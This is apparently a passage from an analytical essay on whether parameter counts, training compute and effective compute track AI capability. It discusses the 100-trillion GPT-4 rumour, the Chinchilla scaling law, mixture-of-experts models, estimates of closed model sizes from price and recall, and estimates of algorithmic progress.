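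Ranking the models by parameter count also ranks them by capability, but there are only four models, and each had more data, more compute and better methods than the one before. The size of the steps is a harder test. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and GPT-4 had only about ten times as many as GPT-3. If each tenfold increase in parameters improved capability by the same amount, GPT-3 should have been twice as big an advance as GPT-4. No single test covers both steps well enough to check, but few people who used all three models would call GPT-4 the smaller advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2023 that the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came from hundreds of small gains that multiplied together.

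### Synapses and the 100-trillion rumour

The most famous use of parameter counts was a comparison with the brain. A parameter usually sets the strength of a connection in an artificial network, much as a synapse connects two nerve cells, and the human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. In *GPT-3 vs Human Brain*, a short video from August 2020, the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman treated parameters and synapses as equivalent and asked what it would cost to train a language model with 100 trillion parameters. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million, so at the same price per parameter the larger model would cost about $2.6 billion. He warned that imitating the brain might take a much larger network.

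There is no good reason to treat one parameter as equivalent to one synapse. The largest system in the 2021 dataset was a Facebook recommender that predicted what people would click on. It had 12 trillion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3, so a one-to-one comparison would place it much closer to a human brain than GPT-3.

A year after the video, the comparison appeared in marketing. In August 2021 the chip company Cerebras announced a system that could run models with 120 trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *World's Largest Chip Unlocks Brain-Sized AI Models With Cerebras CS-2* compared that figure with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Future Timeline (2021) quoted the announcement's claim that for language models "insights scale directly with parameters". Under the scaling law, doubling the parameters lowered the loss by 5%, which is far from direct proportion. Cerebras had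 tested the system with made-up parameters because nobody had trained a model that large.

The rumour about GPT-4 started in the same month. In WIRED's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said that "from talking to OpenAI", GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and was several years away. Feldman was selling hardware for models of that size, and no one at OpenAI confirmed the number. On 11 September the website Towards Data Science published *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters*, which stated the number without a hedge and added that it was 500 times the size of GPT-3.

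Some arithmetic would have raised doubts about a model with 100 trillion parameters. Even with no more training text than GPT-3, it would have taken 6 × 100 trillion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 570 times GPT-3's total. Villalobos and colleagues cite a setup of 3,072 GPUs for training a dense model with a trillion parameters. At that ratio, a 100-trillion-parameter model would also have needed about 300,000 GPUs, eleven times as many as Summit, the world's fourth-fastest supercomputer in 2022.

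Altman had already cast doubt on the idea in September 2021, when he hinted at an informal online meetup that GPT-4 might differ from GPT-3 more in efficiency and data quality than in size. The Decoder reported that Altman had the summary of that meetup removed, which probably limited how far the correction spread. In January 2023 a tweet with the 100-trillion-parameter figure went viral, one of many posts that showed a huge circle for GPT-4 beside a tiny one for GPT-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*, Altman called it "complete bullshit", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted a parody of the picture.

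Two months later, in an interview with Altman, Fridman took the blame for the picture. It came from a talk about GPT-3 and the brain, in which Fridman had used the name "GPT-4" loosely for a future model. A journalist had taken a snapshot of the slide. That explains the circles but not Feldman's remark about OpenAI. It is still unclear whether Feldman had heard about a long-term ambition, misunderstood something, or picked up the same comparison with the brain.

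GPT-4 was already out by then. If the 1.8 trillion estimate is right, the rumour of a brain-sized model was too high by a factor of 55, but GPT-4 was still very capable. In the same interview, Altman compared the interest in parameter counts to the old race for gigahertz in computer processors, when buyers looked at clock speed instead of what the machine could do. Meyer (2023) reported that Altman went further in April, saying that the era of "giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways.

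## Why parameter counts came apart from capability after 2022

DeepMind published the best argument against giant models a year before Altman spoke of their end. The largest language models of 2020 and 2021 had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Once developers corrected this and began to consider running costs, parameter count became a much poorer guide to capability. By the end of 2024, a model with 14 billion parameters could match one with 405 billion.

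### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*^α is the penalty for limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the penalty for limited training text. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can reduce one penalty only by increasing the other. The best balance is to increase *N* and *D* at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model should be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much text.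 Under the Kaplan law, it would be more than five times larger.

Some of the constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got

loss = 1.817 + 482/*N*^0.3478 + 2,085/*D*^0.3658

The original fitting program had stopped too early, and its constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original paper, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

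DeepMind tested the idea by training a model called Chinchilla with roughly the compute it had used for an earlier model, Gopher. The loss figures in the table come from the corrected formula.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6*ND*) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
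| Penalty for limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla's smaller size hurts its performance relative to Gopher, but training on nearly five times as much text helps it more. It did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It narrowly beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, at predicting the last word of a passage (77.4% against 76.6%).

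Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable training runs at that scale, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms their guidance. It also reviews proposed explanations for why Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer. According to one, much of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding tables out of the parameter count, the same choice that had made their curves so tidy.

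The Chinchilla law mainly made it misleading to compare the parameter counts of models from before and after 2022. It did not by itself ruin parameter counts as a proxy for capability, because under the law a larger training compute budget still leads to a larger model.

### Small models with long training

Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how to train a model to a given level of performance with the least compute. Developers also pay to run the model each time someone uses it, and that cost rises with the number of parameters.

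Under the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, could reach the same loss with 3.6 trillion training tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla. But running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model would save 70 billion operations per token. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. With 100 million users at 1,000 tokens a day each, that would take less than a month.

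Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argues that this happened after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when demand far exceeded what the companies had planned for. Meta's 70B Llama models became more capable over 17 months with no change in parameter count. Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, has an ECI of 114. Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, has 123, and Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, has 127.

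Distillation, which means training a small model to match the performance of a larger one, also makes small models better. In the simplest version, the large model writes high-quality training examples for the small one. Other versions use the large model's internal data, such as the probability it gave to every possible next token, which carries more information than the token alone. The small model's parameter count leaves out the larger model, even though the small model's ability depends on it. Erdil guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models.

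Erdil gives two more reasons why models shrank. Developers can use compute to generate better training text rather than train a bigger model. And reasoning models produce many tokens for every one the user sees, which makes a small, fast model more valuable.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks one or a few of them for each token. Developers can therefore add experts, and with them parameters, while adding little computation per token. Google's Switch Transformer, from 2021, sent each token to a single expert per layer. Hoffmann and colleagues list it at 1.7 trillion parameters and GLaM, another Google model, at 1.2 trillion. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion, ten times as many as GPT-3. A ranking by total parameters would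 have put all three above every dense model of the time, and above Chinchilla a year later.

By the end of 2024, some of the best open models used the design, and which of two models was larger could depend on whether total or active parameters were counted. DeepSeek-V3, released that December, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. Llama 3.1-405B is dense, so all 405 billion of its parameters are active. DeepSeek-V3 therefore has about 1.7 times as many total parameters as the Llama model but about one-eleventh as many active ones. It scores 133 on the ECI, and the Llama model scores 129.

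Some developers now put both the total and active parameter counts in a model's name. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is a 35B-A3B model, with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and Qwen 3.5 Plus is a 397B-A17B. They came out nine days apart in February 2026. Plus has 11 times the total parameters and almost six times the active ones, but it scores 147 against 144 for Flash, a smaller difference than either count would suggest.

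### Size and score since 2023

Data that Epoch AI published in September 2026 let readers compare size with ECI across many models. The table lists a few of these models with their 90% intervals.

| Model | Released | Parameters | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 126 | 121–130 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 112 | 104–119 |
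| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | 112 | 104–116 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 129 | 125–131 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 131 | 125–132 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | About 21 billion | 137 | 128–139 |

Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B came out in the same month and got the same score, although Falcon is about 25 times larger. The three Llama 3.1 models, which share a recipe, give a rough idea of how much the extra size should add. They have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and score 115, 125 and 129, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, Falcon should have scored 11 points higher than Mistral. The intervals on the two scores are wide enough that either model could really be several points better than the other, but a lead of 11 would be surprising.

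Within a family, larger models still usually score higher. Six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, score 87, 102, 107, 113, 116 and 119, in order of size. Exceptions include Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, which scored slightly higher than the larger Inkling in July 2026. Across families, release date and training recipe matter more than size. Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 96 in February 2023, and seven months later Mistral's model of about the same size scored 112.

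Training aimed at the benchmarks probably explains part of the small models' scores, especially for Phi-4, whose lead over Llama 3.1-405B is well within the error. Such training seems to be more common among developers of open-weight models, and every model in the table except GPT-4 is open-weight, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. By the Llama rule of thumb, gpt-oss-20b should score about 15 points below GPT-4, yet it scores more than 10 above, and even the bottom of its interval is higher than GPT-4's central score. For parameter count to remain a good proxy for capability, benchmark training would have to account for about 26 points, more than four years of progress at the pace before reasoning models.

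Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a more extreme example. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report attributes this to careful selection of the training data. This is weaker evidence than the ECI comparisons because the benchmarks could have been picked to favour OLMo.

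### The end of disclosure

A more basic problem with using parameter counts after 2022 was that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing them. Reported counts in Stanford HAI's chart rise steeply until 2022 and then stay near one trillion for three years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most compute-intensive models, and HAI thinks the flat line probably understates growth. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate without the developer's help, kept rising in the same data.

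The models with undisclosed parameter counts are mostly the most capable ones, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its size. A chart of reported counts therefore shows what the more open developers are building. Its line stayed flat while the best ECI score rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Reported counts are useless as an indicator of capability whether the line is flat because models stopped growing or because developers didn't publish the sizes of larger ones.

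### Estimates from price and speed

Outsiders have tried to estimate the parameter counts that companies don't disclose. Erdil's method, from December 2024, relies on larger models needing more computation per token, which makes them slower and more expensive to serve. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens a second for each user, and GPT-4o produced 100 to 150.

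Erdil then modeled how fast and cheaply a company could serve scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 an hour per chip. GPT-4o's speed and price were consistent with a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters. Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 60 tokens a second for $15 per million tokens, which suggested a larger model of around 400 billion parameters.

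Erdil warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because the profit margins, chips and software behind each service are unknown. Any error in the 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4 would also affect the estimate. It is more certain that GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4, because a price cut of five-sixths together with a doubling of speed is hard to explain otherwise. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 129 and 130 on the ECI, a little above GPT-4. If Erdil is roughly right, leading models became several times smaller in 2024 while their scores rose.

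### Where size still predicts: obscure facts

A model can solve an equation by reasoning, but it can't work out facts such as the year a particular bridge opened. It has to store them in its parameters, and experiments suggest that a parameter holds only about two to four bits of factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this limit to estimate the size of closed models from the facts they can recall.

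Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many of the hard ones ask for the founding year of a little-known institution, or for a computer scientist's research area and one piece of that person's work. Li used six models of increasing size to set the tiers. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it and the third doesn't. Li then plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the parameter count for open-weight models. In the revised version of the paper, which uses 93 of them, accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Li uses the fitted line to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

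The first version, in April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly on social media. Two critics who post as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran Li's code in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious faults. The scoring took off a point for each wrong answer, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said otherwise. That mostly helped small models, which guess a lot. It flattened the line relating score to size, so the high scores of the best models corresponded to much larger sizes. The critics also judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong, often because two researchers had the same name.

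Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The critics offered this figure to show that reasonable changes in method could shift the estimate more than sixfold, not as the model's true size.

Li revised the paper in response. The new version no longer penalises wrong answers, drops 89 defective questions, and estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimates are fragile for the largest models because only two open models with about 1 trillion parameters or more set the upper end of the calibration line, and because each extra point of accuracy raises the estimated size by 16%. The method infers size from accuracy, so a model that declines to answer when it is unsure looks smaller than it is. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus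 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 are estimated at 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters, while their ECI scores rise from 155 to 158. Li attributes the falling estimates to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models.

The relationship between size and recall is better supported for open models. The critics confirmed that recall rises with the logarithm of size, and that it has not improved over time for models of a given size. Li compared this pattern with results on four published benchmarks, using scores that developers had reported for open-weight models.

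| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 91% | 0.1 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 69% | 0.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 52% | 2.0 points |

Models of a given size gained about 24 points a year on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, but almost nothing on obscure facts. This is probably the clearest evidence of why parameter counts became a worse measure of capability. They still measure how much a model can remember, but better training has improved how well a model of a given size can reason. Some of the GPQA gain could come from tuning to the benchmark, and the table doesn't show how much.

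For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters predict recall better than active ones, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41%. The critics think this gap is exaggerated because active counts fall in a narrow range, but they agree that the total is the better predictor. That makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts. The total is therefore the right count for estimating how much a model remembers, though not for estimating its training compute.

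### Erdil's forecasts

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because developers could switch from the Kaplan law to the Chinchilla law only once and better chips make large models cheaper to run. In December 2024 Erdil estimated an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

Two years later, the forecast is still hard to judge. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described in February 2025 as its largest model yet, supports Erdil, as do Grok 3 and Grok 4. Elon Musk, who owns their developer xAI, announced in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, and 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes this as double the size of the base model for Grok 3 and 4. For the other leading closed models there are only estimates. Li's revised figures are 3.0 trillion for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.0 trillion for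 GPT-5 and 0.8 trillion for Claude Opus 4.1, but all three intervals include GPT-4's 1.8 trillion. The critics' corrected figure for GPT-5 is 1.3 trillion, which would make it smaller than GPT-4 and count against the forecast. The forecast looks more likely right than wrong for the leading closed models. It would fail if open-weight models counted too, since DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 are all smaller than GPT-4.

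Even a correct estimate of a model's size would have been a poor guide to its capability. GPT-4.5 scored 138 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 141.

Erdil's other forecast gave a 60% chance that the size of frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation's release, so it runs until 2028. Erdil based this partly on price, estimating that a model with 100 trillion parameters, the size in the old GPT-4 rumour, would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens to use, close to the cost of hiring a person for the same work. The forecast has held so far. In April 2026 Musk said that xAI was training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, and the larger is only about three times the size of Grok 3. Neither was on sale in early December, and Grok 5, which xAI had planned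 for the first quarter of the year, was still unreleased.

The models xAI released in the meantime were smaller. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported in June that the company's new V9 model had 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model it was then selling. The older model therefore had around 500 billion, a sixth as many as Grok 4. In July Musk announced another model with 2 trillion, according to Jin (2026), in *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi*. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported that V9 became the basis of Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 has about half as many parameters as Grok 4 but an ECI seven points higher.

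## Training compute and effective compute

A parameter count leaves out how much text a developer trained the model on. Training compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so it is the main alternative to the simpler counts. The 2020 "biological anchors" forecast used it to predict when AI would transform the economy, and lawmakers have since written FLOP thresholds into AI regulation.

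### Estimating compute that nobody has published

Outsiders can estimate training compute either by counting the operations, using the model's design and the amount of training data, or by multiplying together the number of chips, their speed and the training time. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) worked out AlexNet's compute both ways.

AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs to process one image. Each pair is two operations, and the backward pass triples the total. The network saw 1.2 million images 90 times each, so training took

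0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The hardware method starts from the two graphics chips that trained AlexNet, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. They ran for about five and a half days, or 475,000 seconds. Chips lose a lot of time waiting for data, so OpenAI assumed that they reached a third of their top speed:

2 × 1.58 trillion × 475,000 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

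The two answers are closer than expected, given that OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its guide to filling in its database, recommends counting operations where possible, because the hardware method requires guessing what share of their peak speed the chips reached (30% to 50% is typical for large runs). Other missing details can matter more. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week of training on one chip but not the number format, which alone could change the answer fourfold. For GPT-4, Epoch had only secondhand reports of the hardware and the training time.

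When there is too little evidence for either method, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. Epoch used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a study of compute trends in China.

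Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores is reasonable for studying how much compute a country's developers use, but circular for testing whether compute tracks capability. If a developer matched a rival's scores with a tenth of the compute, the method would assign the new model about as much compute as the rival's, so an exception to the relationship would appear to confirm it. This matters for models like GPT-4o, which scored higher than GPT-4 but was probably much smaller. Epoch labels these estimates so that users can filter them out, and warns users to exclude them from any comparison of compute with benchmarks.

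### Three eras of growth

OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute covered 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's Go and chess programs in 2017. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. A doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. OpenAI concluded that it was worth preparing for systems far more capable than those of the day.

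Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If the progress of those years required a 300,000-fold increase in compute, then each advance took a lot of compute, and progress should slow once budgets can't keep growing at that rate.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compiled data on 123 milestone systems and found a slower, more complicated trend in training compute.

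| Era | Systems | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The third era overlaps the second because it describes a separate group of models. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, a few large companies trained systems with about 100 times more compute than the trend for everyone else. OpenAI had fitted a single trend to both groups. Training compute grew about 300,000-fold in the roughly 62 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, but doubling every 5.7 months would have given only a 1,900-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 160 is roughly the size of the one-time jump to the large-scale group.

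The same jump explains why a 2021 analysis found almost no growth. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, because AlphaGo Zero was so far above the trend of its time. But Sevilla and colleagues sorted the models into regular and large by judgement, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

Compute tracked AI progress better than parameter count did in this period. It started to grow much faster at about the time deep learning took off, while model sizes showed no sign of AlexNet's breakthrough. The data can't show whether the faster growth in compute or the rise of deep learning came first, because there are only 19 systems from before 2010 and the results barely change if the second era starts in 2012.

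Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and the computing performance that a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold, which together make about fivefold. Training runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year. They can't keep getting longer for much more time, because Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and frontier models would reach that limit around 2027.

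### How well compute predicts scores

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models' training compute with their scores on two tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, but scores were more scattered.

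There are two problems with using this comparison as evidence. Newer models, such as Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, did better than older ones with the same compute, so some of the apparent effect of compute must be due to the passage of time. There were also no usable compute estimates for many of the best models, including o1, so the comparison leaves out the models for which a proxy would be most useful.

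A cleaner comparison uses models that share a training recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares four sizes of model in each of three generations of Meta's Llama and finds that a tenfold increase in compute adds an average of 0.39 units of capability. This is about 9 ECI points, since the 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 20 points.

At this rate, fivefold growth a year should add about 6 points a year to the ECI. Non-reasoning models did gain about 6, but their recipes were improving too, so compute explains less of that gain than the match suggests. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, with no matching acceleration in the compute data. Epoch fits a single growth rate to the whole period since 2020. Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter even slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year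 from 2024. Anyone forecasting capability from compute in the summer of 2024 would have missed the faster rise in scores.

### Algorithmic progress

Training compute misses some progress because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

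Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If a developer uses ten times the compute of an old model and methods that are three times as efficient, the effective compute is 30 times higher. The old methods would have needed 30 times the old model's compute to do as well.

No single language benchmark has lasted long enough for the AlexNet approach. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted a formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using how well they predicted the words in three standard collections of text. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the real numbers of parameters and tokens with effective ones that grow with the date:

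effective parameters = *N* × e^(*a* × years)

effective tokens = *D* × e^(*b* × years)

If a later model has the same *N* and *D* as an earlier one but a lower loss, the fit attributes the difference to the date. The rates *a* and *b* therefore measure the speed of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues tried many versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain a year. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, equivalent to gains of 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

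They then multiplied this by the growth in physical compute between 2014 and 2023:

22,000 (efficiency) × 1,000,000 (compute) = 22 billion

The product is rough because its factors cover periods of different lengths. The first is nine years of doubling every 7.5 months, and the second is ten years of doubling every six months. Using nine years for both gives about 22,000 × 260,000 ≈ 6 billion. Either way, physical compute accounts for somewhat more than half of the doublings, so Ho and colleagues concluded that scaling had mattered more than better algorithms.

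The Rosetta Stone paper estimates a higher rate from benchmark scores. In its formula, capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*, the term *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. The Llama families give an average *k* of 0.168, using natural logarithms. To gain 0.297 units through compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times as much, so a year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute. The result is very sensitive to *k*. With a *k* of 0.12, as the Llama 3.1 models suggest, algorithms account for more of the improvement and the estimate rises to 20-fold. The full range of estimates is from 1-fold to 50-fold.

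### What the efficiency figure captures

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain with small-scale experiments, but couldn't. They reverted components of a small modern transformer, such as the method for encoding word order, to older versions one at a time. Most of the changes had improved efficiency less than twofold. The separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient because the improvements overlapped.

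They attributed the missing gains to changes that help more at larger scales. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, all the changes they studied give a combined gain of 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and switching from the Kaplan scaling law to the Chinchilla scaling law accounts for a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

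If that is right, researchers can't multiply compute by a separate efficiency factor, because the efficiency gain depends on the amount of compute. Someone with a 2012 budget would benefit little from the methods of 2023. The measured rate of improvement would also depend on the baseline model. Algorithms seem to improve for as long as budgets grow when the baseline is an LSTM, but may hardly improve at all when it is a transformer that already follows the Chinchilla law. The main weakness of this argument is that it extrapolates from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 10²³ FLOP.

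Another explanation is better training text. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), noting that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it apparently from AI laboratories. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. An older model such as Llama 2 probably still beats Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts, but few people test for that. This fits Li's finding that recall of obscure facts has barely improved for models of a given size, and means that part of the efficiency gain comes from narrowing what the model learns.

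Distillation also makes training compute harder to count. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from and took 3% as much compute to train. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, now accepts much of this. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho agrees that better data and scale-dependent changes probably both matter, and describes Parker Whitfill's argument that the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Ho also points out that none of the published estimates fully covers post-training, the stage after training on bulk text, which includes reinforcement learning. Estimates that try to include it are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic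 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. This measures how quickly others can copy a known result, which may be easier than getting there first.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, rebuilt from separate changes, at 10²³ FLOP | 2.2× |
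| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× (1.5–64×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many benchmarks | 6× (1–50×) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess in 2026, with post-training | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025, with post-training | 16–60× |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists two other estimates alongside the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found, and they imply similar halving times of 6 and 7½ months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, one of the other estimates is based on falling prices, and the last is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

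With physical compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows between tenfold and 250-fold a year across Ho's range. After three years the low and high estimates differ by a factor of more than 15,000, so effective compute is much further from a direct count than training compute is. Researchers work out the efficiency factor from how well models perform, so effective compute will rise whenever scores do, and comparing it with capability can't show it to be wrong. It is useful for dividing past progress between hardware and methods, but it provides no independent evidence that progress happened.

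### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time

Reasoning models weakened the link between training compute and capability in two ways. First, extra compute began to improve models more when spent on post-training than on pretraining, the first stage of training on bulk text. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, so tripling post-training compute raised the total by only about 2%. With the new reinforcement learning methods of late 2024, tripling post-training compute improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, which would have almost tripled the total.

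Epoch estimates that a developer could then reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

Developers could scale up post-training with little additional compute only while it used a small fraction of pretraining compute. By one estimate, they were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches it in eight months, and tripling it from there would double total training compute.

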